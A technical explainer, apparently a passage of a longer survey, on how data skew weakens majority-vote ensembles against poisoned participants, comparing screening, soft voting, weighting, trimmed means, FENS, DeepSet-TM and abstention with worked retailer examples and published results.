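Only FedSurrogate increases the number of honest errors that the vote can absorb. FLAME lowers this number slightly but raises the error rate that the vote can tolerate, because half of the remaining voters would have to be wrong for the vote to fail, compared with 37.5% without screening. FLAME's rejections are therefore tolerable if they fall on honest models at random. If they fall on the retailers that sell coats, the vote on coats becomes less reliable, as it did with the accuracy check.

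Across four datasets and three attacks, FedSurrogate rejected 1.1% to 9.1% of honest models. FLAME rejected 31% to 32%, which suggests that its rejection rate depends more on its settings than on the data. If it keeps 11 of 20 models and catches all four attackers, it must reject five of the 16 honest ones, or 31%. FLShield, which checks models on held-out data, rejected few honest models but caught a third or fewer of the attackers in 11 of 12 tests. SafeNet's accuracy check is similarly weak against backdoors.

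These rates come from tests by the designers of one of the detectors, at a single level of skew. They also depend on tuning. When Abacha and colleagues raised their detector's threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10, the share of honest models rejected fell from 24.7% to 3.7%, and the detector still caught 99.8% of attackers. They could choose the best setting because they knew who the attackers were, but a group of retailers would not know this.

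It is also unclear how well the method would work for a vote. FedSurrogate collects evidence about each participant over 100 rounds of training, but a retailer submits its finished model once. Comparing parameters makes sense only if all the models start from the same pretrained model, because networks trained from different random starting values can have very different parameters even when they make similar predictions.

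### The case for screening

Chaudhari and colleagues' main reply to the problem of skew is that SafeNet "fails fast". Because each owner trains its own model, the group can check with little effort whether the models do well on the common validation set. If they don't, the owners can choose another method before anyone relies on the vote. Here low scores are a warning about the whole arrangement, and the builder doesn't have to remove anyone.

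Screening also limits the attackers it doesn't catch. If the validation set is clean and the threshold is high enough, a poisoned model must classify most ordinary photographs correctly to keep its vote. The attacker can then do harm only on selected photographs or those with a trigger, and the model's votes on the rest are useful.

Abacha and colleagues' results suggest that screening need not reject many honest participants. Their shared model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one trained by ordinary averaging without a defence, while the backdoor's average success rate fell from 82% to 1.8%. Strict screening makes more sense for a shared model than for an ensemble, where a missed attacker controls only one vote. When an ensemble classifies a coat, wrongly rejecting a model that recognises coats reduces the correct label's lead over the runner-up by one vote, as much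 as admitting a poisoned model that votes for the runner-up.

A builder who finds a suspicious model can first check what its retailer sells and compare the ensemble's accuracy on each class with and without the model. If accuracy on coats falls without the model, the model is probably worth keeping unless there is other evidence of poisoning.

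## How extreme data skew weakens the vote

Removing a model that recognises coats takes away one correct vote when the ensemble classifies a coat. When most retailers sell only a few kinds of garment, many correct votes are missing from the start because few models recognise any given class. The correct answer then leads by less, so some predictions are wrong even without an attack, and an attacker can change the rest by poisoning fewer retailers.

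### Ten retailers and ten classes

Suppose each of the ten retailers sells r of the ten classes, and r retailers sell each class. Each model is right on the classes its retailer sells, but it is wrong on all the others because it never predicts a class missing from its training data. A poisoned retailer controls one vote, and a tie counts as a changed prediction.

If r is 10, all ten models vote "coat" for a coat. The gap is 10, so the prediction survives four poisoned retailers.

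If r is 5, five models vote "coat" and the other five must vote for another class. As long as no wrong class gets more than two of those votes, "coat" leads by at least three and the prediction survives one poisoned retailer. But if all five uninformed models choose "shirt", the vote is tied and a single poisoned retailer can change the prediction.

If r is 1, each model gives the same answer to every photograph, so every class always gets one vote. For any photograph, a poisoned retailer can vote for some other class, which then wins with two votes.

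| Classes per retailer (r) | Poisoned retailers survived if the wrong votes are spread out | Poisoned retailers survived if as many as possible go to one lookalike class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | None, as the vote is tied |
| 4 | 1 | None, as the vote is tied |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | None, as the vote is tied |
| 1 | None, as the vote is tied | None, as the vote is tied |

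The lookalike never wins outright without an attack, because only r retailers sell it. The middle column also shows that, with ten voters, a prediction needs at least 2t + 2 correct votes to survive t poisoned retailers, so it needs four to survive one.

Real models don't guess evenly among the wrong classes, and those trained on similar stock tend to choose the same lookalike. If the five uninformed models at r = 5 did guess independently and evenly among the nine wrong classes, no wrong class would get more than two votes on about 90% of photographs.

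Informed models also make mistakes, and a vote with few informed models tolerates fewer of them. Suppose each informed model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and always chooses the lookalike when it is wrong. With r = 10, the vote is right on 96.7% of photographs and would stay right on 87.9% if any one retailer were poisoned. With r = 5, suppose two of the uninformed models choose the lookalike and the other three choose three different classes. The vote is then right on 73.7% of photographs and would stay right on only 32.8% if any one retailer were poisoned. Halving the number of informed models thus raises the error rate without an attack from about 3% to 26% and reduces the number of certified predictions by more than half.

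These figures assume that a model's accuracy on its own classes doesn't depend on r. A specialist with the same number of photographs as a general retailer has more photographs of each garment it sells, so its model may well be more accurate on those garments. Real retailers also divide the classes less evenly, which weakens the vote on classes that few of them sell.

Skew also makes it matter more which retailer is poisoned. When the item is a coat, a poisoned retailer that sells coats can narrow the gap by two votes, while one that doesn't can narrow it by at most one. *BadFU* (2025), on backdoors in federated learning, describes it as plausible that a malicious participant holds most of the data for some class when there are few participants and their data differ greatly. If the only large bag shop is poisoned, hardly any honest votes for "bag" remain.

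### SafeNet's test with varying α

Chaudhari and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST to test the effect of skew, with ten owners and the same three-hidden-layer networks as in their attack experiments. For several values of α, they measured the vote's accuracy and how often a worst-case adversary succeeded with backdoor and targeted attacks.

As α fell, accuracy dropped and the attacks succeeded more often. The vote remained reasonably robust at α = 1, where the sources are already quite different, but broke down at α = 0.1. The models' average accuracy on the shared validation set was only 17% at that level, and Chaudhari and colleagues recommend not using SafeNet in such cases. They attribute the breakdown to disagreement among the models, which lets a few poisoned votes decide the outcome.

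With ten voters, an average accuracy of 17% means that each image received 1.7 correct votes on average. A prediction needs four correct votes to survive one poisoned owner, so at most 1.7/4, or about 42%, of the validation images could have been both correctly classified and certified. The real share was probably much lower, because reaching this limit would require every image to have either exactly four correct votes or none.

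The Dirichlet formula helps to explain why the breakdown happens between α = 1 and α = 0.1. The table below gives the expected numbers for ten owners and ten equally common classes, using Chaudhari and colleagues' convention. It counts an owner as knowing a class if the class makes up at least 1% of the owner's data.

| α | Classes that one owner knows | Classes that no owner knows | Classes that one to three owners know | Classes that four or more owners know |
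|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 0.4 |

At α = 0.1, hardly any class has the four informed voters it needs. At α = 1, more than half the classes have enough, but about four classes still don't. The 1% cutoff is arbitrary, and models can learn something from fewer examples. Still, an overall result at α = 1 can look reasonable even if several classes have no guaranteed protection.

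Chaudhari and colleagues write in their abstract that the benefits of voting hold "even in many non-iid settings", meaning that the owners' data differ. This experiment supports that claim for moderate skew on one fairly easy dataset, but it does not support using the vote when each source has data from only one or two classes.

### Newer results at low α

In 2026, Seo and colleagues tested plain voting without attackers, at values of α down to 0.05. They trained three, five or seven models separately and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows the results for a vote of five small networks on CIFAR-10. The last column is again the average accuracy multiplied by the number of voters.

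| α | Average model | Best single model | Vote | Correct votes out of five, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 55.99% | 57.95% | 60.66% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 41.39% | 50.28% | 54.04% | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 36.48% | 41.48% | 48.88% | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 28.52% | 41.74% | 40.59% | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 23.72% | 40.50% | 29.66% | 1.2 |

Moderate skew widens the vote's lead over the average model from about five points at α = 1000 to more than 12 at α = 0.5 and 0.3. The models are less accurate than with even data, but they make different mistakes, and the vote corrects many of them. At α = 0.05, the vote is only six points better than the average model and 11 points worse than the best one. So few votes are correct at this level that most predictions probably wouldn't stay correct if one model were poisoned, since a vote of five needs four correct votes for that.

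The other datasets show a similar pattern. Across all six, which include two sets of medical images, the vote was less accurate than the best single model in ten of the 20 settings with α at or below 0.1, but in only two of the 30 with a higher α. Eight of the ten failures were votes among three models, where two uninformed models that agree can outvote an informed one. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because Seo and colleagues identified the best one by its test accuracy. A builder would need labelled photographs of every class to do the same.

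The same α also means milder skew in Seo and colleagues' test than in SafeNet's. Seo and colleagues divide each class among the sources, while SafeNet draws a class mix for each source, so Seo's α of 0.1 is closer to SafeNet's α of 1. The vote may therefore already be a poor choice on a harder dataset such as CIFAR-10 at a level of skew that SafeNet tolerated on clothing images.

Averaging the models' probabilities was usually more accurate than counting votes in these tests, sometimes by 20 points. But on CIFAR-10 with five models and α = 0.05, its accuracy was 28.60%, about the same as the vote's.

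In 2024, Allouah and colleagues found a similar decline for equally weighted averages of 20 models. On pictures of house numbers, accuracy fell from 51.99% at α = 0.1 to 38.91% at 0.05 and 20.31% at 0.01. Dividing the same data among more sources also lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, it fell from 62.70% with five sources to between 46% and 50% with ten, 20 and 50.

Recent work provides less evidence about attacks at this level of skew. Dhasade and colleagues tested averaging against several attacks, but only down to α = 0.3. SafeNet's 2022 experiment is therefore still the more direct evidence for α = 0.1, though it covers only one dataset and one type of model.

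Two other papers study the extreme case where each source has only one class. *FederatedFactory* (2026) reports that ordinary federated learning also collapses in this case, because the sources' updates pull the shared model in conflicting directions. On CIFAR-10, *FedCC* (2026) found that existing methods reached at most 12.7% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%, while its own joint training method reached 67.3%. One-class sources therefore contain enough information for a useful classifier, but training separate models and counting their votes doesn't recover it.

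### The same α can give very different ensembles

Accuracy at low α varies widely between random splits. For a five-model vote at α = 0.05, Seo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 29.66% with a standard deviation of 10.94 points, so a single split could make voting look tolerable or useless.

In *FedReason* (2026), a study of jointly trained models, one random split of CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 gave a single source almost all the images of one class. The sources also differed greatly in size, and training steps per source in each round ranged from 12 to 264 across splits. Every method's results varied widely between splits.

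A vote that loses the source with almost all the images of a class could lose the class entirely. Another split with the same α might spread that class across three sources and leave a different source with none of its images.

At its lower end, the r-classes example is more orderly than a random split. If ten retailers each sell one randomly chosen class, several may sell the same one. Suppose four sell only sandals and the other six each sell a different class. "Sandal" then gets four votes on every photograph, including those of coats, and each of the other six classes gets one. Poisoning one retailer wouldn't change any of these predictions, although the ensemble is right only on sandals. Wide vote gaps alone therefore don't show that an ensemble can cope with skew.

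### Natural differences between sources

Except for the retailers' examples, the results above come from synthetic splits, in which researchers remove classes from sources at random. Natural collections can differ in other ways. Allouah and colleagues used a medical image dataset divided by where the data came from, in which the largest source had about 12,000 samples and the smallest had 225. The main problem for a vote there might be unequal amounts of data rather than missing classes.

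SafeNet's test on naturally split data used 100 EMNIST writers. Training one model per writer gave higher certified accuracy than grouping the writers, even when many writers' data was poisoned.

This is a milder case than Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.1. Writers differ mainly in their handwriting, and an average character still got about 54 correct votes out of 100. If no wrong class gets more than 13 of the other votes, such a prediction stays correct even with 20 poisoned writers. The test shows that a vote can work with weak models as long as most of them have learned something about every class, but it doesn't cover the case where most were trained without any examples of the character.

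It also doesn't settle whether grouping is worse when sources lack whole classes. With r = 3, ten separate models can't guarantee any prediction against a poisoned retailer. Suppose the builder instead trains one model on each of the 45 pairs of retailers, and each model learns all the classes its two retailers sell. Then 24 models learn any given class. One poisoned retailer affects nine models and can cut the correct class's lead by up to 18 votes. If all 24 models would vote correctly without poisoning, the prediction survives as long as no wrong class would get more than five of the other 21 votes. Pairing gives each model more classes, which matters for specialist retailers but probably much less for writers who all use the same alphabet.

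Certificates from evenly divided data are even less relevant to specialists. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reached a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious, but it distributed the digits evenly, so almost any group of clients could learn all ten.

The skew in a real group's data depends partly on why its members work together. Seo and colleagues expect organisations that combine their models to have complementary data, since otherwise they would gain little from each other. If that is right, a plain vote will often work worst for the groups with the strongest reason to cooperate. A shop that sells only shoes has a lot to gain from a model that recognises coats, but its own model will vote for the wrong answer whenever the item is a coat.

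### Rare classes lose their certificates first

Overall accuracy can stay high while one class loses all its protection. The following example assumes that customers mostly send photographs of garments that nearly every retailer sells, that informed models are always right, and that the wrong votes are fairly spread out.

| Class | Share of customers' photographs | Retailers that sell it | Votes, starting with the correct class | Poisoned retailers survived |
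|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common classes | 90% in total | 9 | 9, 1 | 3 |
| Dresses and sandals | 8% in total | 5 | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Bags | 2% | 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

With no poisoned retailers, the vote classifies every photograph correctly. Its certified accuracy is 98% against one poisoned retailer and 90% against two or three. Yet a single poisoned bag seller can make the vote misclassify every bag, because it can reverse the three-to-two lead for the correct label.

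Even certified accuracy doesn't show this problem if the builder averages it over all photographs. With one poisoned retailer, the average is 98%, or 90% if each class has equal weight, although certified accuracy for bags is zero.

The fewer retailers sell a class of garment, the sooner that class loses its protection. If each retailer in the example stopped selling a few garments, the bags would soon be misclassified even without an attack. Dresses and sandals would lose their certificates next, while the seven common classes could each lose several of the models trained on them and still be classified correctly with one retailer poisoned. An attacker who wants to do lasting harm without being noticed would start with the bags, since errors on 2% of photographs hardly change the overall accuracy.

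The published results are of limited use for finding a class that has lost its protection, because both Chaudhari et al. and Seo et al. report how α affects accuracy averaged over all classes. Two classes could have lost all their protection at α = 1 without the averages showing it.

### Warning signs and when to stop

Label counts can show that a class is unsafe before anyone trains a model. If a group of ten retailers must tolerate t poisoned members, a class can't be safe when fewer than 2t + 2 of them have enough photographs to learn it. Even 2t + 2 may not be enough, because the wrong votes may all go to one lookalike. To be safe in that case, the class needs more than 5 + t correct votes. With one poisoned retailer, a class therefore fails if three or fewer retailers have enough photographs, and passes if seven or more do and their models are accurate. Between four and six, the result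 depends on the measured votes. The counts are reliable only if the retailers report them honestly.

After training, the models' average accuracy on a balanced test set, multiplied by the number of models, gives the average number of correct votes per example. With ten models at 17% accuracy, the average is 1.7 correct votes, and there is little point in examining individual certificates. At 50%, the average is five, and the builder has to check how the correct votes are distributed over the classes.

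This check can mislead retailers if each runs it on its own stock. An outerwear shop would see only coats and pullovers, so its own model would look excellent and the vote would look poor. *HE-OFT* (2026) measured this problem in fine-tuning across sources that each hold a few of 77 classes. The sources had to choose between two arrangements, one of which gave each source a personal model. In one set of twelve settings, each source judged the options on its own held-out data, and the majority chose the personal models every time but was right only once. Scoring both options under the whole group's class mix gave the correct choice in 12 of 15 settings.

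Some signs of a weakened vote can be found without computing certificates. The vote may be less accurate than its best member on the same balanced test, as it was in half of Seo and colleagues' settings with low α. A class may also win far more often than it appears in the test set, possibly because several retailers share the same speciality. And if accuracy on bags falls sharply when the builder leaves out one retailer, the vote on bags depends on that retailer's honesty.

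When only a few classes fail these checks, the retailers can keep using the vote for the others. If bags fail, they could ask another bag seller to join, or have a person check any photograph that may show a bag. That person should see photographs when the ensemble answers "bag" and also when "bag" gets nearly as many votes as the winning class, because the ensemble can mistake a bag for something else. If one of the three bag sellers is poisoned, the other two may still give "bag" enough votes to trigger the check.

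If most classes fail, as they would at SafeNet's α = 0.1, the group should stop using the plain vote. Claiming to tolerate fewer poisoned retailers won't help, because the ensemble may misclassify many photographs even when no retailer is poisoned. Adding retailers helps only if they sell the missing garments.

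## Combining predictions in other ways when sources differ

A group that has to give up majority voting can keep its trained models and combine their predictions differently. Most alternatives give more influence to models that are better at recognizing a class, so an outerwear shop's model counts for more than a shoe shop's when classifying a coat. A poisoned source can exploit this extra influence, whereas majority voting limits it to one vote.

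### Averaging class probabilities

Soft voting averages the probabilities that the models give each class and returns the class with the highest average. Suppose four of ten models have learned to recognize coats, and the other six had no coats in their training data. Given a photograph of a coat, the four give "coat" 95% and "shirt" 5%, while the six give "shirt" 50% and spread the rest over classes other than "coat". A majority vote returns "shirt" by six votes to four, but soft voting returns "coat", which averages 38% to 32% for "shirt".

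This works only if the uninformed models are unsure. If they gave "shirt" 70%, "shirt" would have the higher average, 44% to 38%. Neural networks are often confident about kinds of objects that were not in their training data, which may be why averaging did no better than voting in Seo and colleagues' most skewed test on CIFAR-10.

A poisoned model can always give one label a probability of 100%. Suppose all ten models give "coat" 60% and "shirt" 40%. "Coat" wins the vote ten to zero and would still win if four retailers were poisoned. If the probabilities are averaged instead, "coat" leads by only 20 points. One poisoned model that gives "shirt" 100% cuts that lead to eight points, and a second puts "shirt" ahead by four.

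A builder can still calculate a certificate by subtracting a rival's probability from the winner's for each model, then leaving out the t models with the largest differences. The prediction survives t poisoned models if the remaining differences add up to more than t for every rival. When every model gives one class a probability of 1, this is the same as the vote-gap certificate. When the probabilities are less extreme, the average often survives fewer poisoned models than the vote does. The run-off election also uses the models' scores, but it limits each model to one vote per round.

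If the server averages raw scores, the unbounded numbers a network calculates before converting them to probabilities, there is no longer a limit on each model's influence. Dhasade and colleagues tested an earlier defence, CoPur, which is designed to reconstruct the honest scores from corrupted ones. When a single attacker among 17 reversed its scores and multiplied them by 16, CoPur's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to chance.

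### Weighting the voters

Weighting can help where averaging fails, because it doesn't rely on models having low confidence when they lack relevant training data. Allouah and colleagues' comparison includes a method that weights each model's score for a class by the share of that class's examples that its source holds. If an outerwear shop holds 600 of the group's 1,000 coat photographs, its model gets 60% of the weight for "coat", while the model from a shoe shop with no coat photographs gets none.

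The retailers report these counts themselves. If the honest bag sellers have 1,000 photographs of bags between them, a poisoned retailer that claims 9,000 gets 90% of the weight for "bag". Even with honest counts, the largest bag seller may decide almost every prediction about bags.

If each voter instead has one fixed weight for all classes, a certificate can still guarantee that the prediction will not change as long as the poisoned voters' combined weight is less than half the winner's weighted lead. A retailer with 30% of the weight could therefore overturn a lead of up to 60 percentage points. Capping the weights limits this damage but also limits how much specialists can help.

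Weights can also depend on which mistakes each model tends to make. Allouah and colleagues tested a voting rule from social choice theory that uses a table of how often each voter gives each answer for each true class. If an outerwear shop's model answers "coat" for 90% of coats and 50% of other items, its vote for "coat" multiplies the odds of a coat by only 1.8. The same vote from a general retailer's model that answers "coat" for 80% of coats and 2% of other items multiplies the odds by 40.

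A backdoored model can get that factor of 40 by accurately classifying the photographs used to fill in the table. If it then votes "coat" for a sandal that carries the trigger, it takes three clean outerwear models voting against "coat" to outweigh it, because each divides the odds by five and two would divide them by only 25.

### Trimmed means and medians

The server can also trim extreme predictions, whichever models they come from, rather than give some models more weight than others. To protect against f attackers, it sorts the models' probabilities for each class, such as "coat", drops the f highest and f lowest, and averages the rest. A coordinate-wise median instead takes the middle value for each class, and a geometric median finds the list of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the models' lists.

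Under skew, the extreme predictions may come from the specialists. Suppose two of ten models have learned to recognize bags and correctly give "bag" 95%, while the other eight give it 0%. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values averages the six remaining zeros, so it gives "bag" 0%.

Dhasade and colleagues found that the trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median lowered accuracy even without attackers. For 17 sources on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.3, the plain mean reached 77.9% accuracy, the trimmed mean 74.0% and the coordinate-wise median 65.0%.

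### When a good estimate of the average gives the wrong class

In Dhasade and colleagues' model of an attack, up to f of n clients can return any probabilities, where f is less than half of n. The server doesn't know which clients these are, and the set can change from one input to the next. The attack doesn't affect the honest models. A poisoned retailer fits this description however it poisoned its model, because the server receives only a list of probabilities from it.

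The robust risk of a combining method is the share of inputs on which some choice of corrupted predictions makes it return the wrong class. Dhasade and colleagues prove that this risk is at most the sum of two quantities. The first is the error of a reference method, such as the plain average, on uncorrupted predictions. The second, the robustness gap, is the share of inputs on which corruption can make the combining method return a different class from the reference method.

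Trimmed means and medians come from research on distributed training, where the aim is to stay close to the honest average. A classifier also has to keep the same class on top, and being close doesn't ensure that. Suppose three models give these probabilities for "coat", "shirt" and "bag":

| | Coat | Shirt | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model C | 50% | 47% | 3% |
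| True average | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| A close estimate | 49% | 50% | 1% |

The estimate is off by one point in two of the classes, but this changes the prediction from coat to shirt. Dhasade and colleagues generalize the example to show that an arbitrarily small error can change the prediction.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which the class can't change. Let the margin be the leading class's advantage in the honest average. Let σ, the model dissimilarity, be the standard deviation of the models' probabilities for the class on which they differ most. A trimmed mean returns the same class as the honest average, whatever f attackers do, if

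margin > 2(√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) σ, with κ = (6f/(n − 2f))(1 + f/(n − 2f)).

With 17 clients, the margin has to exceed about 1.8σ if there is one attacker and 5.6σ if there are four. Skew makes this condition harder to meet because it lowers the margin and raises σ. In experiments at α = 0.5, 1 and 1000, the trimmed mean's error under attack fell as the ratio of margin to σ rose, as the theorem suggests.

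However, the condition is very strict as a certificate. If all 17 models are completely certain, it guarantees a prediction against four attackers only when all 17 agree, while the vote-gap certificate does so with a vote of 13 to four. For a trimmed mean, a builder can get a better guarantee by direct calculation. The builder sets the t highest probabilities for the winner to zero and the t lowest for each rival to one, then trims the lists as usual. If the winner still leads every rival, t attackers can't change the result.

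### FENS, a trained combining model

The sources can train a small neural network to combine the models' outputs instead of choosing a rule in advance. In FENS, Allouah and colleagues' version of this method, each source trains its own model on 90% of its data and sends the model to a server, which sends all the models back to every source. The sources then use the remaining 10% of their data to train the combining network together by ordinary federated learning.

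For 20 sources and ten classes, the network takes in 200 scores, passes them through 40 hidden units and returns ten scores, so it has only 8,400 weights to learn. It can learn that a prediction of "ankle boot" is weak evidence when it comes from a shoe shop's model, which predicts it for every input, but strong evidence when it comes from a general retailer's.

The table compares FENS with an equally weighted average and with the best of six other one-shot methods. A different method was best in each of the three CIFAR-10 rows.

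| Dataset | α | Equal average | Best one-shot method | FENS | Gain over the best one-shot method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 48.40% | 64.14% | 75.61% | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 39.56% | 41.25% | 68.22% | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 15.66% | 29.98% | 44.20% | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 27.41% | 42.38% | 51.11% | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 20.56% | 39.01% | 49.70% | 10.6 |
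| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 16.59% | 28.98% | 44.46% | 15.4 |
| House numbers | 0.1 | 51.99% | 72.38% | 83.64% | 11.2 |
| House numbers | 0.05 | 38.91% | 70.63% | 76.76% | 6.1 |
| House numbers | 0.01 | 20.31% | 69.71% | 57.35% | −12.3 |

On CIFAR-10, FENS beats the equal average by 27 to 29 points at all three levels of skew, although both combine models trained on skewed data. The models therefore contain much more information about the right class than averaging uses. On the house numbers at α = 0.01, a method that trains a classifier on synthetic images did better than FENS.

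FENS needs 3.6 to 4.3 times as much communication as the other one-shot methods, mostly because every source has to download all the models. On CIFAR-10, full federated learning needed 11 to 22 times as much communication as FENS and was at most 3.1 points more accurate.

The small network also did better than averaging, class-count weighting and the voting rule based on error tables. Only a mixture of experts beat it, and only at α = 0.01. In this method, a larger network takes the image itself as input and determines which models to rely on. Its advantage makes sense when each source has about one class, because the main task is then to find a model trained on the image's class.

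These experiments included no attackers, but an attacker could exploit FENS in several ways. A poisoned bag seller can label its 10% so that the combining network learns to follow its model on bags. It can also send harmful updates while the network is being trained. Because it receives everyone else's models, it can look for photographs on which they disagree. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the extra rounds of training increase exposure to attack, but note that only the combining network is affected. This limit offers little protection, because the combining network determines every prediction.

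FENS also has no certificate based on counting sources, because the network may rely entirely on one model for some class. It does make recovery easier, because if the retailers discover that a source was poisoned, they can remove its model and retrain only the small network.

### DeepSet-TM, a combining model trained against attacks

DeepSet-TM, a method by Dhasade and colleagues, keeps the trained combiner but prepares it for corrupted predictions. A server trains the combiner on its own clean labelled data, so poisoned sources can't interfere with this step. The method has three parts.

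The combiner is a DeepSet, a type of network whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. It passes each model's probabilities through the same small network, averages the results, and passes the average through another small network that returns the class. It can learn which patterns of predictions tend to go with which class, but unlike FENS, it can't learn that a particular model is the bag specialist. This loses some useful information and also prevents the combiner from learning to trust a poisoned source more than the others.

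During training, the server repeatedly chooses up to f models at random and replaces their predictions with false ones. It adjusts the false predictions over 50 steps to do as much harm as possible, then trains the combiner to return the right class despite them. Ignoring the order of the models makes this practical, because there are 2,380 ways to choose four attackers from 17 models but 57,120 if their order matters. The researchers found that 300 random choices were enough.

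When the trained combiner makes a prediction, a trimmed mean replaces the averaging step between its two small networks. A second theorem extends the condition on margin and dissimilarity to this design. The extended condition is hard to turn into a useful certificate because it adds a factor for how strongly the two networks can amplify a change in their inputs.

The tests used 17 clients, four of them adversarial, and six attacks. In the simplest attacks, the adversarial clients reversed their predictions or assigned 100% probability to a wrong class, such as the second most likely one. In the most elaborate attack, they searched step by step for the most harmful probabilities. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most. AG-News is a collection of news articles sorted by topic.

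| Dataset | α | Plain mean | Best of trimmed mean and two medians | DeepSet-TM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 33.5% | 36.9% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 24.6% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 13.6% | 16.4% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 48.4% | 54.8% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 39.3% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 25.8% | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| AG-News | 0.8 | 65.6% | 65.8% | 81.0% |
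| AG-News | 0.5 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 77.5% |
| AG-News | 0.3 | 36.8% | 37.3% | 59.5% |

At α = 0.5, DeepSet-TM beats the best simple rule by 4.7 to 22.2 points. On CIFAR-10 its lead grows with skew, from 14 points at α = 0.8 to 27 at α = 0.3. Four attackers still lowered its accuracy at α = 0.5 by about 22 points, from 70.5% without attackers.

Most of this lead comes from the step-by-step attack, which closely resembles the one used to train DeepSet-TM. Without that attack, its lead over the best simple rule at α = 0.5 shrinks to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on AG-News. At α = 0.8 on CIFAR-10, the coordinate-wise median matches it. The large lead still matters because a capable attacker could use the step-by-step attack against a mean or median.

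DeepSet-TM's worst-case accuracy may be lower than the table suggests. On AG-News at α = 0.5, the step-by-step search left its accuracy at 83.2%, while a simple attack reduced it to 77.5%. The search therefore missed more harmful false predictions, and a better search might find even worse ones.

The main tables also omit plain majority voting. The closest method they include repeatedly leaves out four random clients, combines the rest and takes a vote over the results. A plain vote might do much better than the mean here, since attackers gain nothing by claiming to be certain. A builder can check this by calculating the vote's certified accuracy for four poisoned voters.

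Finally, the server needs a lot of clean data. Dhasade and colleagues reserved 10% of each training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, while the 17 clients averaged about 2,650 each. The server could train its own classifier on the reserved images and ignore the clients, but the comparison doesn't include this option. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, a single model trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images reached 56.39% accuracy, more than DeepSet-TM's 48.2% under attack. The two studies used different networks, so these results aren't directly comparable, but a retailer with 5,000 trusted photographs has reason to try training its own classifier first.

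### Abstaining when the vote gap is small

If the retailers have no trusted data, they can keep using majority vote and send photographs with small vote gaps to a person, as they might to guard against targeted attacks. To withstand t poisoned voters, the ensemble should answer only when the gap is larger than 2t.

An attacker who controls t voters can still prevent answers, and only photographs with an original gap above 4t are certain to get one. With ten retailers, two of them poisoned, an answer is guaranteed only if the original vote was unanimous.

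SafeNet's certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 imply that a vote that abstained when the top two classes were two or fewer votes apart would classify 51.9% of images correctly without an attack, instead of 62.8%, and at least 39.8% with one poisoned owner. Under strong skew, the vote would abstain on nearly every photograph of a rare garment, and people would have to check them. Abstaining also can't prevent mistakes that most of the honest models share.

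Individual models can abstain too. FedOV, a one-shot method that Allouah and colleagues describe, trains each source's model to recognise inputs from classes missing from its training data. Suppose three of ten retailers sell bags, and the other seven models abstain on a photograph of one. "Bag" wins by three votes to none, and poisoning any one retailer can't change that result. If the seven had voted anyway and two of them had picked the same wrong class, poisoning a single retailer could have changed the prediction.

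The vote-gap certificate still applies when models abstain, because one model can change the gap by at most two. Letting individual models abstain is therefore the most attractive change for a skewed ensemble without trusted data, provided that each model abstains when its prediction is likely to be wrong. A builder can test this by running each model on photographs of classes its retailer doesn't sell.

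### Training on pooled data instead

None of these rules can make a model trained only on shoes recognise a coat. If the retailers pool their photographs, one model can learn every class they sell, and the skew between them no longer matters. Federated learning keeps the photographs private but works less well when the skew is extreme. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 78.73% at α = 0.1, compared with 75.61% for FENS. At α = 0.01, where the skew is greater, its accuracy was 39.32%, compared with 44.20% for FENS.

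Pooling also removes the limit of one vote per source, and hashing the pooled data doesn't restore it. Training one model per group of sources keeps part of that protection.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found that robust rules can protect federated training less well than a plain mean when sources differ greatly. In their setting, poisoned sources have false labels but otherwise follow the agreed training. In each round, every source sends a gradient, which describes how the shared model should change to fit that source's data. The server combines the gradients with either a plain mean or a robust rule.

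Let δ be the share of poisoned sources, ξ the largest distance between an honest source's gradient and the honest average, and A the largest such distance for a poisoned source. The error that remains after long training is of order δ²A² with the plain mean and δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² with a trimmed mean. When sources are similar, ξ is small and the trimmed mean has the smaller error. When each source holds its own class, ξ is about as large as A, and the plain mean matches the best any method can achieve without knowing which sources are poisoned. Ignoring constants, the trimmed mean's error is then 1.6 times the plain mean's with 10% of sources poisoned, and more than six times with 30%.

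Like the detectors used for screening, a robust rule can mistake an honest but unusual source for a poisoned one. If only one retailer sells bags, discarding its gradient prevents the shared model from learning about bags, whereas a false label can change a gradient by only a limited amount.

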